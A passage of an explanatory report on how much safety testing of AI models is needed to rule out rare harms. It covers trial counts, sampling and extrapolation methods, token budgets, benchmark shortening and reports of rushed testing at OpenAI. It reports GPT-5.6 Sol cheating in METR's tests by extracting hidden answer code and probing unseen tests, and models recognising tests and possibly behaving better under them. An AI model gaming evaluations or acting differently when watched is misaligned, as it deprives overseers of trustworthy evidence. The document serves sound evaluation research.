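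Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks how far a clean result should change someone's mind. Kaur compares two hypotheses: the model fails at a worrying rate *p*, or at half that rate, which would be acceptable. A clean result multiplies the odds of the worrying rate by

((1 − *p*)/(1 − *p*/2))^*n*.

The same test gives good evidence about a common harm but almost none about a rare one. Kaur measures the change in odds in bits, where one bit doubles or halves the odds. If the worrying rate is one in a thousand, 520 clean trials multiply its odds by 0.77, a change of 0.38 bits. Someone who thought that rate had a 50 percent chance of being the true one should lower that to 44 percent. If the worrying rate is one in a hundred, the same trials change the odds by 3.78 bits, and the probability falls from 50 to 7 percent.

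Kaur also finds that above a certain failure rate (0.13 percent for 520 trials), a clean result provides more evidence than a single failure. At a worrying rate of 1 percent, it provides 1.4 times as much. Both results then suggest that the lower rate is the true one, because a model with the worrying rate would fail about five times in 520 trials.

The amount of evidence needed depends on the stakes. Suppose a regulator starts at even odds that a model is unsafe and considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. By Kaur's rule, the odds that the model is unsafe must fall by a factor of 100. That takes 915 clean trials if the worrying rate is 1 percent, 9,204 if it is 0.1 percent and 92,097 if it is 0.01 percent. With a limit of 100,000 trials, a clean result cannot halve the odds for harms rarer than about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur assumes this limit, but large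 developers can already exceed it when a model does the grading.

Kaur audited eight public test suites of 250 to 2,100 items to see whether they were large enough to rule out given failure rates. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 percent, with less than a 5 percent chance of false certification, takes 299 trials without a failure, and seven of the eight suites are large enough. Ruling out a rate of 0.1 percent takes 2,995, more than any of the suites contains. A model that fails 0.1 percent of the time would pass all 520 items in AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, 59 percent of the time, and all 313 in StrongREJECT 73 percent of the time.

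Comparing two models is harder still. If one fails 1 percent of the time and the other half as often, the suites have between a 15 and a 59 percent chance of detecting the difference. Raising that chance to 80 percent would take about 3,700 prompts for each model. The audit uses only the size of each suite and assumed failure rates. Two of the eight suites do not try to draw out harmful answers, since one checks whether models refuse harmless requests and the other consists of multiple-choice questions. But the arithmetic alone shows that such suites suffice for common harms and not for rare ones.

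Measured rates suggest that many real harms are rare in this sense. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a study for OpenAI, used a model to grade ordinary ChatGPT conversations. Across nine kinds of forbidden content and four models, violation rates ranged from about 0.1 to 110 per 100,000 responses. At the highest rate, a sample of 520 ordinary responses would include no violation 56 percent of the time. At the lowest, it would take about 3 million responses without a violation to show that the rate was no higher.

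Testers usually avoid this problem by choosing difficult prompts, on which models fail much more often. This is a good way to find faults, but *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) distinguishes it from testing whether a system is fit to accept. A study of nine large IBM products found that about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Removing 100 of these faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2.

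Similarly, an upper bound from difficult prompts applies to difficult prompts, and further evidence is needed to connect it to ordinary use. On OpenAI's challenging prompts for extremist content, four successive models had a failure rate of 0.0 percent. Yet from the first of these models to the second, the failure rate in actual use rose about 18-fold, from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000 responses.

Williams and colleagues take real conversations with an earlier model and have the new model write the next response. This method correctly predicted whether the rate of forbidden content rose or fell in 12 of the 13 cases where it changed by at least half, compared with 7 of 13 for the challenging prompts. The method still needs very large samples. To find new kinds of misbehaviour, the researchers assumed that their audit would notice any kind that appeared at least ten times. With about 700,000 responses,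 that gives a detection limit of about 0.003 percent, nearly seven times the limit the rule of three would give if one sighting were enough. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a million simulated ones.

### When trials are not independent

All these figures assume independent trials, and test prompts often come in families written from the same template. If a model handles one member of a family safely, it will probably handle the others safely too, so they add less information than their number suggests. A standard correction, which Kaur uses as a rough guide, divides the number of trials by

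1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*,

where *m* is the number of prompts in a family and *ρ* is the correlation between their results. With ten prompts per family and a correlation of 0.1, 520 trials are worth about 274, and the upper bound roughly doubles to 1.1 percent. In the extreme case, 3,000 trials made up of 30 templates with 100 identical outcomes each are worth 30 trials, and the upper bound is 9.5 percent.

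Before testers drop reworded prompts to shorten a test, they have to measure how closely the results for similar prompts correlate. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, found that harmless-looking changes of wording can shift the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. When asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, the model Qwen2.5-7B had about a 1 in 5,000 chance of giving a harmful answer. For the most harmful of 25 rewordings, the chance was 45 percent.

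Answers to the same prompt are also related to each other. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, treats them as independent for convenience and warns that the resulting error margins may be too narrow. Kaur gives an example from Anthropic's 2023 report on Claude 2, in which testers collected five answers to each of 328 prompts and counted four prompts with a harmful result. That puts the rate per prompt between 0.33 and 3.09 percent. Users receive individual answers, but the report does not give the number of harmful answers, so readers cannot calculate the rate per answer.

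When an attacker adapts each attempt to the last, the attempts depend more strongly on each other. Kaur counts a campaign of 100 such attempts as one trial, because repeating it would mean starting again with a new attacker or random seed. Counting the attempts separately would make the test look 100 times larger than it is.

The most serious dependence arises when a model recognises tests and behaves better in them, because every result then depends on whether it recognised the test. Recognising a test is often easy. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts into tests and real use, it labelled as tests at least 98.9 percent of the transcripts from each group of traditional tests and 5.4 percent of real conversations. It labelled simulated conversations as tests at a rate close to that for real ones.

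The judge also has to be accurate. If it misses one harmful answer in five, finding none in 520 trials is compatible with a true rate as high as 0.72 percent, rather than 0.57.

### How fewer trials can be enough

It takes many independent trials from ordinary use to learn about rare failures. Several methods need far fewer, but each relies on an assumption in place of the missing trials, and a shortened test is as good as the long one only if that assumption is true.

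The evidence in a clean result depends on how differently safe and unsafe models behave in the test. Suppose an expert attack succeeds against 90 percent of unsafe models and 10 percent of acceptable ones. If the attack fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine, which lowers a 50 percent probability to 10 percent. One replication then provides 3.17 bits of evidence, compared with 0.38 bits from the 520 prompts. Kaur calculates that matching it would take about 4,400 prompts. A high attack success rate is not enough to make an attack a good test. If an attack succeeds against 90 percent of unsafe models and 85 percent of acceptable ones, five failed replications provide only 2.92 bits.

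These percentages are illustrative, and the comparison is generous to the expert. No attack is likely to distinguish so cleanly between a model that fails once in a thousand uses and one that fails once in two thousand. A clean distinction is more plausible for a question such as whether a model knows how to make a particular poison.

Testers assume that the attack works as well on the new model as on a reference model known to have the fault, and they need further trials to measure its success on that reference. For example, 29 successes in 29 attempts would support a success rate of at least 90 percent. Testers can run these trials before the new model exists and reuse the results for later releases, so the work need not delay a launch. However, if the new model recognises tests and the reference does not, the attack will seem better at telling faulty models from sound ones than it is.

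Angell and colleagues estimate how often a model gives a harmful answer to a particular request by sampling from a deliberately unsafe version of it, made by shifting the model's internal activity in a direction associated with harmful answers. They then weight each answer by how likely the original model is to give it relative to the unsafe version. If the unsafe version gives a certain harmful answer 10 percent of the time and the original gives it once in 10,000, each occurrence counts as one thousandth. About 50 of 500 samples from the unsafe version would contain that answer, so the estimate would be 50/500 × 1/1,000, or one in 10,000. Sampling the original 500 times would most likely produce no harmful answers.

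In tests on small open models, this method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling. It requires access to the model's weights and a reliable judge, and it assumes that the unsafe version produces the same kinds of harmful answer as the original. If the original fails in a way that the unsafe version almost never does, the estimate will usually be too low, and evaluators will not be able to tell from the samples.

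The same weighting works for questions. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) concentrates its tests on the kinds of input where a model tends to fail, then corrects the estimate for that selection. It reports a standard error of about 1 percent of the estimate for failure rates between 0.1 and 0.01 percent. At 0.01 percent, direct sampling would need about 100 million trials for the same precision. The method assumes that failures follow a pattern and that the search has found the kinds of input where they occur.

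A related method estimates the probability of a rare event in stages. If one prompt in ten produces a long answer, and one in ten of those produces a very long one, the chance of a very long answer is one in a hundred. Adding stages makes it possible to estimate rarer events. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used this method to estimate how often models produce runaway answers, with as few as 200 evaluations. They needed a precisely defined population of prompts, so they generated artificial ones from random numbers. They say the results compare models under controlled conditions and do not estimate rates in actual use. This limitation matters more for a release decision than the reduction in the number of evaluations.

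**Extrapolating from the worst cases seen.** A model that refuses a dangerous request every time in a test may still have a small chance of answering it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures this chance for each request in a test set, takes the ten highest values and extends the trend to a larger number of requests. If *q* is the chance for the worst request among *n*, the method assumes that −log(−log *q*) rises in a straight line with log *n*. Suppose the worst of 100 requests has a one in a million chance of being answered, and the worst of 1,000 has a one in 10,000 chance. The trend then predicts about 0.2 percent for the worst of 10,000 and 1.7 percent for the worst of 100,000. A developer could learn from a test of 1,000 requests that someone is likely to find one that works much more often than any in the test.

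The researchers tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the settings they tried, 72 percent were that close, and 34 percent were too low. Errors of this size matter little if the forecast is a thousandth of the acceptable level, but a forecast just below that level is weak grounds for release.

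In place of the missing trials, the forecast assumes that the trend continues beyond the data and that users will send the same kinds of request as the testers did. The second assumption fails when attackers adapt to the model. For most of the experiments, the researchers also measured the chance of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses answers that give the same instructions in other words. Angell and colleagues instead estimated the chance of any answer the judge counts as harmful, and used those estimates for similar forecasts. From 30 percent of a set of 7,725 reworded requests, they predicted the worst cases among the rest. They split the set at random, so nearly every original request had versions in both parts. Wholly new requests would be a harder test.

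In *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025) ask how many answers a model will give to a prompt before one is unsafe. They train a second model to predict this number from the prompt, then use a separate set of prompts to adjust the predictions. This gives each new prompt a lower limit, such as 200 safe answers, which should hold for about 90 percent of prompts. The method allows the answers to one prompt to depend on each other, which avoids one weakness of simple counting.

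The method assumes that future prompts come from the same population as the test prompts. The 90 percent is also an average over all prompts, so the limit could fail much more often for a dangerous group of them, and a 10 percent failure rate would be too high for a release gate meant to catch rare harms. The method also takes a lot of computation to set up. The main experiment used about 30 million answers from a small Llama model, graded by an automatic toxicity detector, though each new prompt then needs only one prediction. Testers must also decide how many answers to collect for each prompt before they see any, so they cannot stop early because the results look good.

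A short test can prove that a model is unsafe. Nazeri and colleagues search the possible answers to a single prompt, following the continuations most likely to become harmful. Because the model assigns a probability to each word it might produce, they can calculate the exact probability of every harmful answer they find. If these probabilities add up to one in 100,000, the model's chance of giving a harmful answer to that prompt is at least one in 100,000. This minimum has no sampling error, provided the judge has classified the answers correctly. A developer could use it to block a release quickly. A search that finds nothing gives a minimum of zero, which is compatible with any failure rate.

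## Experiments that change the amount of testing

Researchers can check what a shorter test misses by comparing the results of more and less extensive testing of the same system. They have varied the computing budget, the number of attempts, the review of results and the number of test items. Few of these experiments were about release decisions, but they show which findings disappear first when testers reduce their effort.

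### Larger computing budgets

The main experiment by McFadyen and colleagues used six models: three successive versions of Anthropic's Opus and three of OpenAI's GPT-5, released between May 2025 and March 2026. Each model tried every task ten times and could submit any number of answers. Only five of the ten runs gave feedback after each submission on whether the answer was right. When a run grew too long for the model's memory, the model wrote a summary to replace the older part.

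The researchers did not need a separate test for each budget. They ran every task at the largest budget, noted how many tokens the model had used when it first gave a correct answer, and worked out from this how it would have scored under any smaller limit. (A model that knows it has few tokens might work differently, so the scores for small budgets are approximate.)

| Test set | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget in the study | Average gain in points |
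|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 0.9 to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 0.5 to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

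On HealthBench, using about 600 times as many tokens barely raised scores, so the usual cap saves compute with little effect on the result. On the mathematics problems and the expert exam, the usual cap lowers scores by an average of about 12 points. Both averages are rough because the gains from extra tokens varied between models by nearly as much as their average size, and the mathematics result rests on only 12 problems.

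The gains on the two software sets look small partly because the table measures them from the top of the usual range of token budgets. *More compute, more capability*, the UK AI Security Institute's summary of this research, reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on these sets by about 25 percent. On TerminalBench, all six models were still improving at 10 million tokens, and about a third of the runs without feedback ended because they ran out of tokens.

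A run counted as a success if any of its submissions was correct, even when the model could not tell which one. Scoring only the first or last submission lowered the results on most of the test sets. Whether the more generous scoring suits a safety test depends on whether a misuser could recognise a correct answer. Someone attacking a computer can see whether the attack worked, but someone asking for expert advice often can't tell whether the advice is right. Feedback also helps the model. On the expert exam, resubmitting added 25.2 points when the model was told whether each answer was right, and 9.3 points when it was not.

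The evidence on cybersecurity bears more directly on release decisions, because a model that can break into computers is dangerous in itself. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* analyzes earlier runs in which ten models attempted 71 exercises. In each exercise, the model had to find a hidden piece of text by exploiting a weakness in a practice system. Attempts were limited to 50 million tokens, and all ten models were still improving at that limit. For about 8 percent of the tasks, models succeeded only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

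Each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same amount, so there was no obvious place to stop. A run with the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. At the average price, five runs of each of the 71 exercises would cost about $3,550 per model, which is very little for a company about to release one. Time and staff may be harder to find. AISI cautions that it ran enough attempts to show that larger budgets help, but too few to measure the success rates precisely. It also cannot fully separate the models' abilities from the help they got from the surrounding software.

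### Why a fixed budget understates newer models most

AISI compared the time a skilled person needs for a task with the fewest tokens any model had used to solve it, across 211 software tasks and 78 cyber tasks. A model needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for one that takes an hour, and billions for one that takes a week. A token cap therefore works much like a limit on task length. No model completed one simulated network attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, until the budget reached at least 30 million tokens.

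A token cap makes no difference on a task that a model could not solve even with unlimited tokens. Suppose a test has three tasks, which need 1 million, 5 million and 20 million tokens. An older model can solve only the first, however many tokens it uses, and a newer one can solve all three. With a cap of 2 million tokens, both models solve one task and look equally capable. With a cap of 50 million, the older model still solves one and the newer one solves three, so the lower cap understates only the newer model's ability.

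The experiments fit this explanation. McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as within a model's reach if the model solved it in at least two separate runs. Newer models had more tasks within reach in all six sets analysed this way, and on the mathematics, command-line and cyber tasks the gains were concentrated among the harder ones. Newer models also solved the tasks within their reach more consistently, except on HealthBench. On four of the six sets, newer models needed fewer tokens for tasks they could solve. This works in the opposite direction because it makes a cap less restrictive, but the effect was weaker and less regular than the gain in reach.

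Allowing more tokens in a test can greatly increase a model's measured time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that it can complete at a given success rate. At an 80 percent success rate on cyber tasks, AISI puts the horizon of the leading models at roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. The upward trend for models released over the previous year was also about 60 percent steeper with the larger budget. A government that relied on the test with fewer tokens would underestimate the models' capabilities and expect them to improve more slowly.

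Newer models did worse than their predecessors on 10 to 30 percent of tasks, depending on the task set, so a tester cannot safely skip a task just because an earlier version passed it.

### Attempts and repeated answers

McFadyen and colleagues compared one run using a fixed token budget with ten runs using a tenth of it each, counting a task as solved if any run solved it. On the expert exam, splitting the budget raised the success rate from 42 to 61 percent. On the mathematics problems, the rate rose only from 63 to 65 percent on average, and it fell for GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6. Several short runs are therefore a poor substitute for one long run when a task needs sustained work.

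As the first section described, repeated attempts at harmful requests raise the attack success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues studied this effect in two small Llama 2 models. They gave each model 100 harmful requests and collected 49 answers per request under each of 49 settings, which varied the randomness of the model's word choice. With one answer per request, about 20 percent of requests succeeded under nearly all the settings. When a request counted as successful if at least one of its 49 answers succeeded, the success rate rose as the answers became more random.

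The average doesn't show how the successes are spread over the requests. Suppose one model always answers 20 of 100 harmful requests and refuses the other 80. A second model always answers 15 and has a 5.9 percent chance of answering each of the other 85. Both give harmful answers 20 percent of the time. After 49 attempts at each request, the first model has still answered only 20 requests, while the second has answered about 96. A test with one attempt per request would give both models about the same score, although the second is far more dangerous when a user keeps trying.

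Readers usually cannot recover the difference later, either. Chouldechova and colleagues ran new experiments because the stored data from earlier ones were not detailed enough to re-analyse. In tests on three open models, *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) found that changing the number and arrangement of attempts could reverse which of two attacks looked more effective. It recommends comparing attacks using the same number of responses for each.

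*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) measured how consistently models refuse harmful requests when no attack technique is used. Four small open models, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, each answered 876 harmful requests 20 times, five times at each of four levels of randomness, for a total of 70,080 answers. Another model labelled each answer as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18 to 28 percent of requests received more than one label across the repeated answers.

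Larsen then checked how well a smaller test of one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, would have done. A single answer matched the most common label among all 20 answers 92.5 percent of the time. Three answers raised agreement to 95.1 percent and ten to 97.8 percent. With randomness turned off, one answer matched the most common label among five 98.7 percent of the time, so repeating the question would have added little. At the highest randomness setting, the figure was 90.3 percent.

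These percentages overstate how well single-answer testing works for most safety purposes, because the reference is a majority vote. If a model complies with a request in 2 of 20 answers and refuses in 18, the majority label is "refusal". A test with one answer will miss the compliance 90 percent of the time, and the calculation will count each miss as a correct result. For a claim that a model never gives a certain kind of help, the right reference would be whether any of the 20 answers gave it.

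By that stricter standard, the model fully complied at least once in 454 of the 3,504 model-request pairs, or 13 percent. In half of those 454, someone repeating the request would need about two tries or fewer on average to get full compliance. In 31 percent of the 454, fewer than one answer in five complied, so testing a single answer would usually have missed the compliance.

The average refusal rate is much less sensitive to the number of answers per request. If testers sample one random answer to each of the 876 requests, the errors on individual requests largely cancel, and the average is typically off by about one percentage point at most. One answer per request may therefore be enough to compare average refusal rates but too few to identify which requests the model reliably refuses.

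Some of the instability also depends on what counts as harm. Results were unstable for 89 percent of the 112 requests about copyright but for none of the 15 about self-harm. Treating partial help as refusal cut the share of requests with mixed labels from 25 to 11 percent. Larsen tested only small models and plainly worded requests, so the figures may not apply to the largest models or to disguised requests.

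### How review changes the result

People have to interpret each test result, and a developer in a hurry may cut that work first. In June 2026 METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks to estimate its time horizon at a 50 percent success rate. The model often cheated. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer, and in others it used its intermediate submissions to learn about tests it was not supposed to see. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic setup.

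| Treatment of runs that broke the rules | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

All three estimates come from the same model and the same runs. METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, but this may understate the model's ability, because it might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Discarding the cheating runs left no data for several of the long tasks that most affect the estimate. METR does not consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement. It used the long-term trend and other test scores supplied by OpenAI to judge that the model was not far beyond the state of the art.

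METR did not vary the hours of review, but the comparison shows that careful review can change the result. A scorer that looked only at final answers would probably have missed much of the cheating and reported a horizon more than 20 times as long. In a test for dangerous abilities, that error could block a release without good reason, while in a test of whether a model can do a job properly, it would make the model look better than it is. A reviewer who mistakes honest shortcuts for cheating would report too short a horizon. Careless review therefore favours release less reliably than a low token cap does, although a team under pressure may be quicker to question the results it dislikes.

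The refusal data show the same uncertainty in judging harm. Two automated judges, a Llama model and a Claude model, labelled the same 35,005 answers and agreed on 89 percent of them. The Llama judge found 1,955 cases of full compliance and the Claude judge found 2,915. Larsen did not have people check a sample, so nobody knows which count is more accurate. The Claude judge was also inconsistent. One model gave five identical answers to each of 154 requests, and for nine of those requests the judge did not give all five copies the same label.

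Poor review of the questions can also distort a result. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten requests about political activities from a published test of attacks. They judged that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy in only one case, while seven were borderline and two were harmless. The high success rate reported for that category was therefore weak evidence about safety. They also cite an earlier study in which automated judges often mistook a harmless behaviour peculiar to Claude 2.1 for a harmful one. An hour spent reading a sample of questions and answers could reveal problems like these that thousands more trials would not.

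### Removing tests from software suites

Software engineers have studied the removal of tests since at least the 1990s. Companies rerun old tests after each change to a program to check that nothing has broken, and the collection of tests, or suite, keeps growing. *An Empirical Study of JUnit Test-Suite Reduction* (Zhang, Marinov and colleagues) mentions a product whose full suite took nearly seven weeks to run. To shorten the run, engineers usually look for tests that appear redundant. They record which parts of the program each test runs, known as its code coverage, and keep a smaller set of tests that still runs every part the full suite did.

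Coverage records which lines of code a test runs, not whether the test would find a fault. Suppose one line of a program calculates an average by dividing a total by the number of entries. A test with three entries passes, but a test with no entries crashes because the program divides by zero. Both tests run the same line, so coverage treats them as interchangeable, and an engineer who keeps only the first would miss the fault.

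Wong, Horgan and colleagues (1995), in *Effect of Test Set Minimization on Fault Detection Effectiveness*, and Rothermel, Harrold and colleagues (1998), in *An Empirical Study of the Effects of Minimization*, both shrank test suites while keeping coverage the same, then counted the known faults that the smaller suites still found. In the journal version of the earlier work, Wong et al. (1998) report little or no loss in fault detection and conclude that a suite's coverage matters more than its size. Rothermel et al., however, found that the loss can be severe.

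Both findings can be right, because the loss depends on how hard the faults are to find. Suppose an engineer keeps 20 of 100 tests, chosen more or less at random among those with the same coverage. A fault that 50 of the 100 tests reveal is almost certain to remain detectable. If only two tests reveal a fault, the engineer has a 64 percent chance of discarding both. If only one does, the chance of discarding it is 80 percent. Reduction will therefore look almost harmless in a study where most faults are easy to find, and seriously damaging in one with many difficult faults.

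*Requirements Coverage-Guided Minimization for Natural Language Test Cases* (2025), a study of tests written in ordinary language, found that overlap among the original tests strongly affected how many faults the smaller suite could still detect. All the methods it compared did better when there was more overlap. Zhang and colleagues point out that much of the early work used small C programs and test suites made in the laboratory. They studied 19 versions of four Java programs, using suites that the programs' developers had built up over time, and found no substantial loss of fault detection. The method of reduction made little difference. It mattered more whether the smaller suite had to run every statement or only every function, and whether they removed single tests or whole groups.

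That study used faults that people had planted in the programs. *Evaluating Test-Suite Reduction in Real Software Evolution* (Shi, Gyori and colleagues, 2018) instead used real failures that occurred when developers changed their code. In up to 52.2 percent of the versions that failed the full suite, the reduced suite missed at least one fault. This was worse than the usual measures of reduction had suggested, and those measures were poor predictors of which reduced suites would miss faults. A team that checks its reduced suite against planted faults may therefore overestimate how well it will catch real ones.

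Engineers can also require the smaller suite to catch every known fault. *Scalable Similarity-Aware Test Suite Minimization with Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes such a method and notes that catching all known faults does not guarantee that the suite will detect future ones. Similarly, a developer who shortens a safety test by keeping only the prompts that exposed problems in earlier models may miss problems that are new in the current model, which the test is meant to find.

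### Shortened benchmarks and rare failures

Tests of language models have grown expensive too, and many researchers now look for small subsets that can replace large benchmarks, the standard sets of questions developers use to compare models. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reviews 119 papers on the subject. For several widely used benchmarks, a subset with fewer than 20 percent of the questions gave results close to those of the full set. Researchers usually consider a subset successful if its estimated score is within a small tolerance of the full score, or if it ranks the models in the same order.

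Very small subsets often fail even by that standard. In *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025) used stored results from hundreds of models to test four methods of selecting questions. They selected questions using results from up to 300 models, then checked whether those questions ranked pairs of other models in the same order as the full benchmark. They called a ranking consistent if it matched the full benchmark at least 80 percent of the time.

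With only ten questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of about 12,000 questions in 14 subjects, no method of choosing the questions could consistently rank models whose scores on the full benchmark differed by 3.5 points. With 25 questions, about half of the comparisons among models of similar size were unreliable. Separating models with fairly similar scores often took 250 questions, and at that size random selection did about as well as the elaborate methods. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026) proposes BestRand, a method that is more accurate and stable than plain random sampling and needs less setup than methods that rely on long records of earlier results.

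Methods that rely on those records use patterns in how earlier models answered, and Ling and colleagues note that their advantage may shrink when a new model is much better than its predecessors. A shortened test may therefore be least suitable for the model that most needs careful testing. Ling and colleagues conclude that no single degree of shortening is safe for all benchmarks, and that testers should leave a comparison unresolved if the remaining questions cannot settle it.

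A smaller set of test questions can preserve scores and rankings but miss rare failures. Suppose a model fails ten questions on a 10,000-question benchmark, for a score of 99.9 percent. A random subset of 250 questions has a 78 percent chance of containing none of those ten. The model would then score 100 percent, only 0.1 points from its score on the full benchmark, and the subset would be excellent by the usual standard. A second model that failed 30 questions would still have a 47 percent chance of scoring 100 percent on the subset.

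Choosing questions to preserve the ranking of models can make this worse. A question that every earlier model answered correctly doesn't help rank them, so the selection method is likely to drop it. In a safety test, that question might be a dangerous request that every earlier model refused. If a new model complies with the request, the developer needs to know, but the shortened test may no longer include it.

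The purpose of the selection therefore matters as much as the number of questions. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), which measures whether attacks can break a model's refusals, starts from 264 requests chosen from about 12,000. Its makers tried the requests on 12 systems and favoured those that most systems handled safely. Two people then picked 24 requests for each of 11 kinds of hazard. This selection is sensible for testing attacks, because an attack can only break a refusal that exists. It would be a poor basis for estimating how often models fail without an attack, since it favours requests on which they rarely do.

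Testers can also select questions to find rare failures. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, described in the previous section, generated many versions of simple mathematics problems by changing the names and numbers. Failures clustered tightly. In one problem about juggling balls, 82 percent of one model's failures involved the fraction 2/7. Concentrating on such cases gave the same precision with up to 156 times fewer runs than random sampling. It also distinguished two models that were both more than 99.9 percent accurate, although one failed about 2.4 times as often as the other (0.061 percent of the time, compared with 0.025 percent). The reduction in runs could be smaller for harmful behaviour in open conversation, which may be less regular than errors in arithmetic.

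Ling and colleagues suggest using shortened benchmarks while a model is still under development and running the full versions for formal reports. The same division would suit a release gate. A developer could run 250 questions every day to see whether training has gone wrong, then run the full set before release, along with a test designed to find rare failures.

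## Reports on testing time at AI companies

The economic models predict that companies racing to launch first will allow less time for testing before each release. Most of the public evidence on how much time they allow comes from journalists, who often rely on anonymous employees, and from the companies' replies. Nearly all of it concerns OpenAI, perhaps because the company tests more hastily than its rivals or because its staff talk to reporters more.

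### From six months to a few days

The usual point of comparison is GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) says the company spent more than six months after training making the model safer and more aligned, meaning closer to what people intend. This work included changes to the model as well as testing, though news reports often describe it as six months of testing. OpenAI's *GPT-4* (2023) mentions additional training on human feedback and reports that the finished model was 82 percent less likely than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, to answer requests for forbidden content. It is unclear how much of the six months was spent on testing.

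GPT-4o, released in May 2024, was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework, a set of rules for testing whether a model could contribute to catastrophes such as biological attacks. Testers did these evaluations in one week, according to a Washington Post report reprinted in the Sun Journal. Three people familiar with the matter told the Post that some members of the safety team felt pressure to hurry because OpenAI's leaders had already set a launch date. Before testing began, the company had invited employees to a launch party.

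An anonymous member of OpenAI's preparedness team also confirmed the one-week figure, which makes it better established than most. The team member said that a week was enough to complete the tests, but that the timing had been "squeezed" and the company was rethinking its approach. An OpenAI spokesperson denied that the company had cut corners, acknowledged that the launch had been stressful, and said the company would allow more time in future.

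A team can do a lot of testing in a week, since ten evaluators working for five days put in as many hours as one working for ten weeks. The team held practice runs in the weeks before launch and had human evaluators standing by in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. Interpreting the results is harder to speed up, and the team warned the Safety Advisory Group, which reviews them and advises OpenAI's leaders, that the group would have little time for its review.

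OpenAI also planned to launch an earlier version of GPT-4o, which the team had already tested, if the tests found anything alarming. A bad result would have meant launching a somewhat worse model instead of giving up the launch, so testers had less reason to fear finding one. But the plan could help only with faults found within the week. Many employees were dismayed by the hurry but expected the model to pass, and the Post did not report any danger that the tests had missed.

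Other tests of the same model lasted much longer. OpenAI's safety report on the model, the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), describes work by more than 100 outside red teamers, people who deliberately try to make a system misbehave. They tested successive versions of the model from early March to late June. GPT-4o's testing therefore lasted one week or nearly four months, depending on which tests are counted. At least a month of the red teaming took place after the launch, perhaps because OpenAI had held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work on them.

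In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave testers from months to days. The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), a summary on Investing.com. TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025) describes them as OpenAI employees and outside testers. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* quotes one current tester who called the change "reckless" and argued that the company should be growing more cautious. The many outlets that repeated these claims all relied on the same eight people.

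The sources also described tests that OpenAI had left out. The company had committed to testing for misuse, such as help with biological weapons, by having experts fine-tune a model (train it further on material chosen for the purpose) to see how much more dangerous it could become. The Decoder reports that the Financial Times found OpenAI had done this only with older, less capable models. The safety report on o3-mini, for example, gave a fine-tuning result for GPT-4o but none for newer models. This complaint is more informative than the number of days spent testing, because it identifies a question that the shorter testing left unanswered.

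OpenAI replied that no standard requires fine-tuning and that it documents its practice openly. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which the company revised four days after the report, asks testers to match their efforts to the access attackers will have. Its example is to test with fine-tuning when OpenAI plans to release a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works. Skipping the fine-tuning test can therefore be consistent with the framework if the model stays on OpenAI's servers. The evidence from that test would be missing, however, if attackers could steal the weights or if OpenAI later let customers fine-tune the model. The framework says that letting customers fine-tune it would call for a new assessment.

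By July 2026, some outside testers had told Axios that they too sometimes had days instead of weeks to study a model before release, in addition to the shared and capped connections described earlier. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, attributed these problems to the testers' dependence on the companies. Developers give access voluntarily, so testers "have to stay on their good side" and are in a weak position to demand more time.

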